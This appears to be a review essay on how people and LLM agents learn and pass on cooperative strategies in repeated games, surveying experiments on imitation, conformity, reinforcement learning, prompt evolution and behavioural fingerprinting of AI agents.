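In the model of Kim and colleagues, newcomers give equal weight to rules that fit equally well. The volunteers' answers split 64, 33 and 3 per cent among the three rules that fitted the seventh record. A tendency to infer punishing rules could make cooperation safer in that model. Suppose a newcomer sees only cooperation, rules out [1, 1, 1, 0] and thinks Win-Stay-Lose-Shift twice as likely as AllC. By Kim and colleagues' condition, she keeps cooperating when *c* is below 4/11, compared with 2/9 under equal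 weights. But every opponent in the nine records defected at least once, so nobody had to guess how a player would respond to a first defection. None of the seven rules was Win-Stay-Lose-Shift or [0, 1, 1, 0], so the experiment does not measure how readily people infer the two rules that matter most in that model.

Of the 414 drawings, 168 showed automata other than the fitting rules on the list. These averaged about three states, although one or two were enough for most of the records. The record with the unexplained move led to the most, 33, and they were also the most complicated, averaging four states. Many people apparently preferred a complicated rule that explained the odd move to a simple rule with one mistake.

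The strategies in these drawings also responded to cooperation with cooperation more often than to defection with defection, and forgiveness was more common in them than betrayal. These two tendencies, which Cusson and Engle-Warnick report separately, are nearly the same. Each state has one arrow for the opponent's cooperation and one for their defection, so a drawing with more arrows leading to cooperation than to defection will show both.

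### Noticing what somebody has avoided

Those volunteers had been told to look for a rule. In *Inferring Behavior From Partial Social Information Plays Little or No Role*, Atkinson, Blakey and Caldwell (2020) tested whether people look for one without being told to, when finding one would help them. Their task resembled Battleships. A demonstrator had ten attempts to search a grid of 400 tiles, 20 of which held a reward, and each attempt allowed 20 misses. The tiles were covered again at the start of every attempt, but the rewards stayed where they were. An observer then searched the same grid while able to see the demonstrator's final attempt.

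Suppose in this attempt Alice collects the rewards she knows about, then checks the tenth row from left to right and finds nothing. Carol sees those rewards and 20 misses. If she realises that Alice has been working down the grid, she can also skip the other tiles in the nine rows above, because Alice has probably checked them already. The rewards were placed at random, so Carol could infer this only from how Alice searched.

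In the first of four experiments, Atkinson and colleagues found no evidence that observers made such inferences. In the second, observers saw more of the demonstrator's behaviour, and regularities were easier to spot. Some drew valid conclusions but gained little from them, and many showed no sign of drawing any. The third experiment arranged rewards more predictably and the fourth let partners interact directly, but neither change produced a benefit. The demonstrator's hits and misses stayed on the screen, so memory was not the obstacle.

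The hidden information here is a person's past searches, whereas Carol needs to know what Alice would do in future. Inferring either one means treating the moves as products of a method. People did this fairly well when it was their only task, but seldom did it unprompted.

### Copying success and copying the majority

A learner can copy a choice while ignoring the rule behind it. *Beyond existence and aiming outside the laboratory* (McElreath, Bell and colleagues, 2008) studied how 163 students decided which of two crops to plant on a simulated farm. One crop yielded 13 units on average and the other 10, and yields varied from season to season. Every 15 seasons the students moved to a new farm, where either crop could be the better one. They worked in groups of four to seven and could look up what each member had planted in the previous season and how much it had yielded.

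The researchers fitted five models of learning to 7,900 choices. In the best model, people give about two thirds of the weight to their own experience and the rest to what others did. For the social part, they compare the average yields of the two crops, and follow the majority when the averages are close. According to the fitted formula, the majority has 62 per cent of the social influence when the averages differ by half a unit, but only 8 per cent when they differ by a whole unit.

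Learners followed the majority somewhat more often than its size alone would predict. If three of four people planted wheat, a learner relying on the majority would choose wheat about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a learner who copied a random person. People outside the laboratory may not follow majorities this strongly. In *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012) invited zoo visitors to answer questions on cards by writing or drawing, and varied the mix of cards already on display. Visitors followed the majority weakly or in proportion to its size.

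The crop experiment supports the assumption that people compare payoffs, but it does not show whether they do so in the linear way that leads to the replicator equation. McElreath and colleagues' payoff-based models use a sharp threshold, so the crop with the higher average payoff gets almost all of the influence that comes from payoffs. They did not test a version in which influence grows in proportion to the difference in average payoff. Including copying also improved the fit only modestly. Compared with random choice, the model with individual learning alone accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in choices, and the best model for 40 per cent.

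### Imitation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues replaced the simulated players of a standard model with 400 students. Groups of 16 played on a virtual four-by-four grid whose edges joined up, so everyone had four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, players chose one move to use against all four neighbours, then saw those neighbours' moves and payoffs. The benefit of cooperation was three times its cost. The neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups and changed every round in the other ten.

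At first, 62 per cent of decisions in the groups with fixed neighbours agreed with the rule "do what the most successful person in view did", compared with the 50 per cent expected if people chose between the two moves at random. Traulsen and colleagues reproduced the average level of cooperation by assuming that people choose at random 76 per cent of the time at first and imitate the best otherwise. In their model, the random share falls by about 4 per cent of its value each round, to roughly 31 per cent at the last decision. Part of that fall may not reflect imitation, since a person who has settled on defection for other reasons will usually agree with the rule too.

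Players switched moves more readily when a neighbour who had made the other move earned much more. The researchers fitted the Fermi rule and got an intermediate β. Payoffs influenced people too strongly for the usual weak-selection approximations to be safe, but people did not copy every better-paid neighbour. Defectors changed their moves less readily than cooperators did.

The experiment also measured how often players switched to a move that none of their neighbours had made, which models treat as mutation. When all four neighbours had made the same move as the player, cooperators switched 28 per cent of the time and defectors 25 per cent. Most models assume that such changes are rare. In this experiment they were frequent enough that clusters of cooperators never became stable, and cooperation did not differ overall between fixed and changing neighbours.

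Traulsen and colleagues count every change of move as a change of strategy. Suppose Erik always cooperates if at least two neighbours cooperated in the last round and defects otherwise. His strategy never changes, but in this analysis he would seem to imitate his neighbours in some rounds and ignore them in others.

Figure ESM1 of *Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation* (Burton-Chellew et al., 2017) shows the results of a public goods experiment in which players decided each round how much of 20 units to contribute to a shared fund. Some players got no information about others, some got information about their own group, and some got different kinds of information about what people elsewhere did or earned. In every treatment with information, the median contribution fell below 3 units by the final round, and in five of the eight social learning treatments it reached zero. Information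 about others never increased cooperation. Contributions were lowest when people could see how successful players behaved, because they preferred copying those players, who contributed little, to copying common behavior.

In experiments, people who could copy either the successful or the common behaviour tended to copy the successful one. This agrees with the models in which people who compare payoffs in a one-shot dilemma abandon cooperation, and it doesn't support the suggestion that conformity protects cooperation.

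### Learning from one's own results

Contributions may fall even if nobody copies anyone. *The stability of conditional cooperation* describes two long-standing explanations. One is that people take time to understand the game and contribute less as they learn what earns them more. The other is that people are willing to contribute as long as others do, and withdraw when others disappoint them. Most experiments show players both their own earnings and other people's contributions, so either could explain the decline.

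Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated the two kinds of information in a game with 616 participants in Switzerland and concluded that learning from one's own payoffs matters more. Similarly, *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* cites an analysis of 237 public goods games, which found that people learned to defect faster in games where it was easier to discover that defection pays.

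Learning from one's own results may also explain a conditional rule found in at least five experiments with groups or networks. People who have just cooperated are more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours cooperated, while people who have just defected mostly defect again, whatever their neighbours did. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, call this moody conditional cooperation and describe it with three numbers. One is the chance of cooperating after a defection, and the other two set the chance of cooperating again and how strongly it depends on the neighbours.

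Cimini and Sánchez simulated populations whose members started with different values of these numbers and revised them in various ways. When players copied a neighbour's numbers, by proportional imitation, the Fermi rule or other methods, usually a single set survived, and it differed from run to run. The level of cooperation depended on the network, unlike in the experiments. Players who adjusted towards the best reply always ended in full defection. The simulations resembled the experiments only when players repeated moves that had satisfied them and avoided those that had not. When the payoff needed to satisfy them lay between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, cooperation settled near 30 per cent on every network, and the three numbers settled close to the experimental values.

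The simulated imitators copy all three of a neighbour's numbers, which nobody in the experiments could see. The result is therefore evidence specifically against exact copying of a conditional rule. Cimini and Sánchez did not simulate players who copy only observed replies or who infer the numbers from behaviour.

*Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration* (Hou, She and colleagues, 2025) models players who learn by copying and by trial and error. A player who revises a move sometimes imitates the neighbours, giving more weight to those who earn more. At other times the player tries the opposite move for a while and keeps it if it earns more than the old one did. Long trials favour cooperation because the neighbours have time to respond. A defector who tries cooperating gradually gains cooperative neighbours, and a cooperator who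 tries defecting loses them.

The model also produces something like moody conditional cooperation. Copying makes everyone more cooperative when their neighbours cooperate. Trial and error strengthens this effect for cooperators and weakens it for defectors, since a defector whose neighbours keep cooperating has no reason to stop defecting.

Hou and colleagues ran no new experiment, and compared general features of their model with earlier results instead of fitting it to the data. One doubtful comparison is their claim that cooperators explored more than defectors in the 2010 experiment but less in an experiment by Rand and colleagues. The 2010 exploration rate for cooperators, 28 per cent, comes from 45 cases and has a margin of seven points, so it may not differ from the defectors' 25 per cent. They also describe the two games as similar, with a benefit-to-cost ratio above the number of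 neighbours, but in the 2010 experiment the ratio was 3 and each player had four neighbours.

### Passing on a solution or a method

A learner who copies what someone did in one case may not learn how to handle the next. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, studied 177 people in chains of eight, where each person saw the previous person's solution. Participants chose eight moves through a network of six nodes. Each move changed their score by a known amount, from −100 to 140 points. People tend to avoid routes that begin with a large loss, even if larger gains follow.

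The researchers made two chains for each of 800 networks. In one chain, the second position went to an algorithm that readily accepted early losses, and participants did not know whether they were watching a person or a program. On networks where the human habit of avoiding early losses lowers scores, the person after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than people in the chains without it. The next person scored about 13 points more, which could be chance, and later people had no advantage. People copied about 17 per cent fewer moves from the algorithm than from a human whose solution scored equally well.

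Brinkmann and colleagues say they studied the transmission of behaviour, not strategy, but they also estimated how strongly people avoided losses. They found less avoidance in those who came directly after the algorithm and concluded that its strategy had partly passed to them. The estimate is based on the routes people entered, including the moves they had just copied, so a person who reproduced the algorithm's route without understanding it would also appear to avoid losses less. To find out whether people had learned the strategy, the researchers would have to give the same people a new network with nobody to copy.

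Learning a method has its own risks. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (Taylor-Davies, 2026) describes simulated foragers who must learn which mushrooms are safe. Some copy another forager's decision to eat or discard a mushroom, while others use that forager's opinion to revise their own beliefs about what makes a mushroom safe. Bad advice spoils one decision for a forager who copies, but it can also spoil later decisions for one who revises their beliefs. In simple environments, foragers with limited perception did worse with such advice than without it. Likewise, Carol risks more by adopting a whole strategy she has misread than by copying one of Alice's moves.

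People can also describe a method in words. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) had successive groups of ten undergraduates play ten rounds of a public goods game in which they could punish defectors. Punishment worked better when more people joined in. In one experiment, each group wrote advice that was read aloud to the next group, and in another, some members stayed on into the next group. Over the generations, the groups became better at coordinating punishment.

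This comes close to transmitting a conditional strategy, because the advice can cover what to do when someone defects. But it spread through instruction and shared experience, and Baum and Richerson measured group behavior, not whether anyone had adopted another person's rule. Advice may also be less reliable about punishment than about cooperation, as messages were in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment.

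### The assumptions that remain untested

Payoff comparison is the best-supported assumption, at least where learners can see both the choice and what it earned. Models with very rare mutation look unrealistic for people, who often try other moves and learn a good deal from their own results. Neither finding concerns the hidden part of a strategy. Experiments on copying nearly always involve a visible choice. Cusson and Engle-Warnick asked people to identify rules but did not have them play afterwards.

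An experiment could test the missing step. Learners would first play against a program that sometimes defects, so that researchers could record their replies. They would then watch a successful pair cooperate in every round, and finally play against a defector. Partial imitators would reply to defection as they had before. Learners who guessed that the pair were playing Grim and adopted that rule would retaliate, even if they had forgiven defections earlier. Researchers could also vary the pair's hidden rule while keeping their visible moves the same. Any model that assumes exact copying would then predict different behavior from learners who had seen identical games.

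## Populations of AI agents

Exact copying of strategies is doubtful for people, who cannot copy one another's strategies directly, but it is possible for AI agents. An engineer who duplicates an agent's program copies every reply it contains, including replies the agent has never used. Whether copying is exact depends on what passes from one agent to the next.

Many agents now run on large language models. An agent's strategy depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and on the prompt, which is the text that tells the model what to do. It may also depend on any text the model has received since. Two agents with the same prompt but different weights may respond differently to a defection.

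| What passes on | Do unused replies pass on too? | Closest parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, prompt and code, unchanged | All of them | Genetic inheritance |
| A prompt that a model has rewritten | Most, with changes | Inheritance with frequent mutation |
| A written strategy or advice | Those the text covers | Teaching |
| The choice of a model and a general instruction | No, the model writes new ones | Copying a friend's choice of adviser |
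| Other agents' moves and earnings | No | Learning by observation, as Carol does |
| Nothing | No | Learning from one's own results |

### Rewritten prompts

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) studied populations of 20 agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents answered the same arithmetic problem. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, each token (a short piece of text) the agent wrote cost 1 unit. Bankrupt agents left the population. To replace each one, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable agents at random and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite its prompt "with variation".

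The agents never learned the payment rule or their results, so they could not plan around them. An agent broke even if it got 80 per cent of its answers right in the accuracy market, or wrote 100 tokens per answer in the token market. The average agent began with 37 per cent of its answers right and about 310 tokens per answer. Without improving, it would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round of either market.

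A trait can spread because successful agents have more copies or because rewriting pushes prompts in a particular direction, and the Price equation has a term for each. To measure the effect of rewriting alone, Pilgrim and colleagues added a condition without payments, in which two random agents left each round and random agents supplied the prompts for their replacements.

| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
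|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Without selection, accuracy rose by 29 points, about half as much as in the accuracy market. The rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it could mean that rewriting favours careful prompts. Rewriting probably contributed less than half of the gain in the accuracy market, because that market replaced only 0.74 agents per round, compared with two without selection.

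In the token market, selection reduced accuracy even though no agent was rewarded for being inaccurate. Agents that wrote more got more answers right, so a charge for writing also removed the accurate agents. One of the surviving prompts contained the line "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, instructions passed from parent to offspring as text. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest that one could see the experiment as cultural evolution, but no agent watched another or chose whom to learn from, so the process is closer to inheritance with a high and possibly biased mutation rate.

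### Written advice

Agents can also write their own strategies after reading those of others. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play a donor game. Each agent started with 10 units and took turns as donor and recipient. The recipient gained twice what the donor gave up. No two agents met more than once, so a donor could reward or punish a recipient only for how it had treated others.

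After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' written strategies, wrote their own and joined the survivors in the next generation. This process continued for ten generations. Average wealth would rise from 10 units to about 30,700 in one generation if every donor gave everything, and would stay at 10 if nobody gave anything.

Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than those on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which earned more than those on GPT-4o. According to Pilgrim and colleagues' summary, cooperation grew over the generations with Claude, did not reliably grow with Gemini, and fell with GPT-4o. When agents could pay to punish others, only the Claude agents used this to earn more. Results also varied between runs of the same model, depending on the strategies the first generation wrote.

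"Cultural" is a reasonable label here, because newcomers learned from several others and wrote something new. Unlike Carol, they read the strategies directly, so they could adopt a rule for punishing defectors even if nobody had used it yet. They also had the same weights as the survivors, so they effectively inherited their way of interpreting the advice.

Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of selection from bias in how new agents write strategies. Claude might have written more generous strategies after reading any examples, successful or not. Choosing the survivors at random in some runs would have tested this. All three models now have newer versions.

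### Copying the choice of model

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 people who each rely on an AI assistant. Each person chooses one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes, Collective or Selfish. For each game, each model has already written 512 strategies for each attitude and turned them into code. The assistant plays one strategy drawn at random from those the chosen model wrote for the chosen attitude.

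People occasionally compare their earnings with someone else's and may copy that person's model and attitude. They do not copy the strategy, because even the assistant's own user typically doesn't know it, so the imitator's assistant draws a new one. This differs from both copying a strategy exactly and inferring it from behaviour. The label "cultural" fits because people learn from their peers and strategies stay hidden, although Willis and colleagues call the model and attitude together a "genotype".

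The imitators follow the Fermi rule with β = 1, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The chance of copying therefore ranges only from 27 to 73 per cent and rises almost linearly with the payoff gap. The shares of the six combinations of model and attitude should roughly follow the replicator equation, even though strategies never pass from one person to another.

People played three games, each lasting 20 rounds. In the public goods game, contributions are doubled and shared equally. In the collective-risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the common-pool game, players draw on a stock that regrows unless they take too much. Welfare is scaled from 0, the worst possible outcome for the group, to 100, the best. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations.

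| Game | Selfish users, groups of 4 | Selfish users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60% | 89% | 65 | 4 |
| Collective risk | 82% | 91% | 57 | 23 |
| Common pool | 44% | 81% | 91 | 15 |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some of them consist entirely of Collective users by chance, and those groups earn enough to attract imitators. Group size also changes the payoffs in the public goods game. A player who contributes 1 unit to a group of *n* gets back 2/*n*, or half a unit in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64. A player therefore gains almost twice as much from free riding in the larger group.

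The number of agents that compare themselves with each other also matters. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in another collective-risk game. Six players with 40 units each could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool held less than 120 units at the end, they lost their remaining units with a known probability. The researchers measured what each model earned in mixed groups, then simulated populations in which agents copy the model of an agent that earns more.

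When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed the least relative to the others in its groups. Members of a group share the same risk, so those who contribute less earn more on average. With a 90 per cent risk of loss, groups formed by selection reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for groups of models chosen at random. In a population of 30 spread over many groups, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed an equal share.

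### Watching other agents

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues ran the same fishing game with two kinds of agent in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2026). Each rule-based agent has numbers for how hard it fishes, how often it inspects others and how large a catch it considers acceptable. It sometimes copies all three numbers, with small random changes, from an agent that earned more.

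The language-model agents read short summaries of what a few others did and how they fared, then decide for themselves instead of copying numbers. They also propose rules for the group and vote on them, and everyone receives the winning rule word for word.

When fish regrew quickly, the rule-based populations lasted longest if they began with a mixture of altruistic and selfish agents, which gave agents more variety to imitate. Mixed populations of language-model agents did not consistently do best. Gupta and colleagues attribute this partly to the absence of copying, which kept these agents close to their initial attitudes. But the two kinds of agent also differ in how they make every other decision, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of copying.

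The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which ones kept the fish from running out or an agent from starving. Populations survived 16.2 rounds on average with neither social information nor voting, and only 17.6 with social information alone, perhaps because the agents who look successful may be the ones overfishing. Populations that started out selfish lasted 38.2 rounds with voting alone, which sometimes worked better than the full system.

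DeepSeek-R1 often lasted all 50 rounds when fish were plentiful, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which both have successors, typically lasted about 30.

Of these transmission experiments, this one is closest to Carol's situation. Agents saw moves and results and had to interpret them. The group's rule was an exception, because it passed between agents in full.

### Agents that learn from their own rewards

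Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, point out that imitation requires individuals to share their strategies and payoffs, which is often unrealistic. Reinforcement learning requires neither. In Q-learning, an agent keeps a score *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each move *a* in each situation *s*, and updates it after receiving a payoff Π and reaching a new situation *s*′:

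$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\Pi + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here α controls how quickly new experience replaces old, and γ is the weight on future payoffs. The other player's strategy does not appear in the formula. In the work that Zheng and colleagues review, two such learners cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they give a lot of weight to past experience (low α) and future payoffs (high γ). They sustain cooperation by playing Win-Stay-Lose-Shift.

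In introspection, a player considers a change to its own strategy and adopts it if that would raise its payoff, so it does not need to copy anyone's strategy. McAvoy and colleagues studied this in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*. In the model, each player has a probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. It repeatedly tries changing one of these probabilities by up to 0.1 and keeps the change if its payoff against the partner's current strategy rises.

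When the cost of cooperation was half its benefit, only about 6 per cent of pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation. Most ended in mutual defection, and pairs that started from AllD (always defect) never left it. But when one player tried to raise the pair's total payoff, and to reduce the gap between their payoffs when it grew large, over 99 per cent of pairs cooperated. That player began to cooperate a little, then made its cooperation conditional to avoid exploitation, until its selfish partner earned more by cooperating.

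Even with introspection, a player has to judge whether an untried strategy would earn more, which depends on partner responses it has not seen. McAvoy and colleagues note that the player only needs to know whether its payoff would rise, not the partner's exact strategy.

Gradient learners change all their probabilities at once, in the direction that raises their payoff fastest. If Bob cooperates with probability *p* after Alice cooperates and *q* after she defects, she gains by cooperating more when *p* − *q* is greater than *c* and less when it is smaller, as in the best-reply model of Kim and colleagues. So she only needs to know whether *p* − *q* is greater than *c*, not Bob's whole strategy.

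Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 gradient learners that all play each other and start with random values of *p* and *q*. With *c* at one half, the population ended in AllD when all members learned at the same speed. When some learned faster than others, it reached Generous Tit-for-Tat, with *p* close to 1 and *q* close to 1 − *c*. At that point *p* − *q* equals *c*, so no learner gains by changing its strategy.

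Few players reciprocate strongly at the start, so everyone becomes less forgiving. Fast learners also stop returning cooperation, but slow learners are still returning it when forgiveness has disappeared. If enough slow learners remain, cooperating becomes advantageous again and the others start to cooperate again too. The learners don't copy each other, but the simulation gives each one the correct direction in which to change its strategy, which real agents would have to estimate from play.

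### Behavioural fingerprints

A developer who wants to know an agent's strategy can test it in many situations and record its replies. Willis and colleagues call this behavioural fingerprinting. They ran each program in a four-player game against every possible sequence of opponents' behaviour. In each round, 0, 1, 2 or 3 opponents can cooperate, so there are 4ʳ possible histories after *r* rounds. Over seven rounds, this gives

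$$\sum_{r=0}^{6} 4^r = 5{,}461$$

situations. For each one, they recorded how often the program cooperated over 30 repetitions. In the public goods game, the Collective strategies cooperated in 68 per cent of situations when Claude wrote them, 67 per cent for GPT and 39 per cent for Gemini. The Selfish strategies cooperated in 8 to 14 per cent.

Such a test reveals replies that might never appear in ordinary play, but the fingerprint depends on the situations tested. The last round contains 4,096 of the 5,461 situations, so a program that cooperates for six rounds and then defects would score only 25 per cent. The simulated populations played 20 rounds in groups of up to 64. A complete fingerprint for the last round of such a game would require testing about 10³⁴ situations, so developers have to assume that a program behaves in large groups as it does in small ones.

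Testing a model only against copies of itself reveals less about its strategy than also testing it against other players. Huynh and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 2 units every round in 99.7 per cent of cases when it played itself, whatever the risk of loss. An agent that always contributes 2 and one that starts at 2 and matches the others would look identical in these games. In a group with five scripted players who gave nothing, Gemini gave 13.6 units on average while the target was still within reach and 0.2 once it was out of reach. Its contributions therefore depend on what others do, which the games against itself had not shown.

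The researchers also set the risk of loss to zero, so contributing could only lower a player's payoff. Four of the five models still contributed, but GPT-5.6 Luna did not.

A fingerprint describes one model with one prompt. When Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases that hinted at equal contributions, Qwen3-235B's average contribution rose from 18 to 35 units. When they used neutral wording and told the model that only its own payoff mattered, the average fell to 8. A strategy written as fixed code avoids this problem because the model has no role once play begins.

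A replacement model may also write different strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated a 2025 benchmark by Willis and other colleagues on newer models. Each model writes aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and these strategies then compete in simulated populations of 12 agents. When eight agents start out aggressive and no agent makes errors, aggressive agents would take over by chance alone 67 per cent of the time.

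With the standard prompt, aggression took over in 66 per cent of runs with ChatGPT-4o but 22 per cent with its successor, GPT-5.4 Mini. The share also fell between Claude versions, from 36 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But when the models critiqued and rewrote their own strategies, the share rose from 50 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 59 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

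Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that outcomes are easier to predict from the company that made a model than from the model's generation. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four new models, while its GPT-4o was the least cooperative in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, which used a different game. Some models in the 2026 experiments also have successors already, so the results describe particular versions.

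### Agents that infer or read each other's strategies

An agent may model its opponent without copying it. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) compares several learners in a game between a worker and an employer who may inspect the work. The simplest uses only its own past rewards. A more sophisticated one predicts the opponent's next move from earlier moves. The most sophisticated also considers how its own moves affect the opponent's expectations and tries to influence them. All of these learners rely on past play, so they can be wrong about a reply the opponent has never had to make.

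Software agents can read each other's strategies. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. A later tournament let programs simulate their opponents instead.

In the 2026 game, each strategy is a prose document on how to treat different recipients, which a language model reads and applies. Agents whose strategies have similar conditions for cooperating can recognise each other and cooperate. A document can include what its author would do in situations that have never arisen, but the outcome still depends on how the model interprets it.

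*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses proof rather than interpretation to determine how eight short programs play when they can read each other's code. The programs include CooperateBot, DefectBot and a version of Tit-for-Tat. The researchers used the proof checker Lean to verify how each pair plays, writing some of the proofs by hand and leaving others to an AI agent. The results hold when the programs have enough computing budget to search for proofs about each other.

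Proofs of this kind apply to programs short enough to analyse, but not to a language model that chooses each move as it plays. Asking the model may not reveal its strategy either. When Huynh and colleagues asked their five models which of two strategies had the higher payoff, two mostly answered that it was contributing nothing. The other three mostly answered correctly at both low and high risk, but contributed almost the same amount in both cases.
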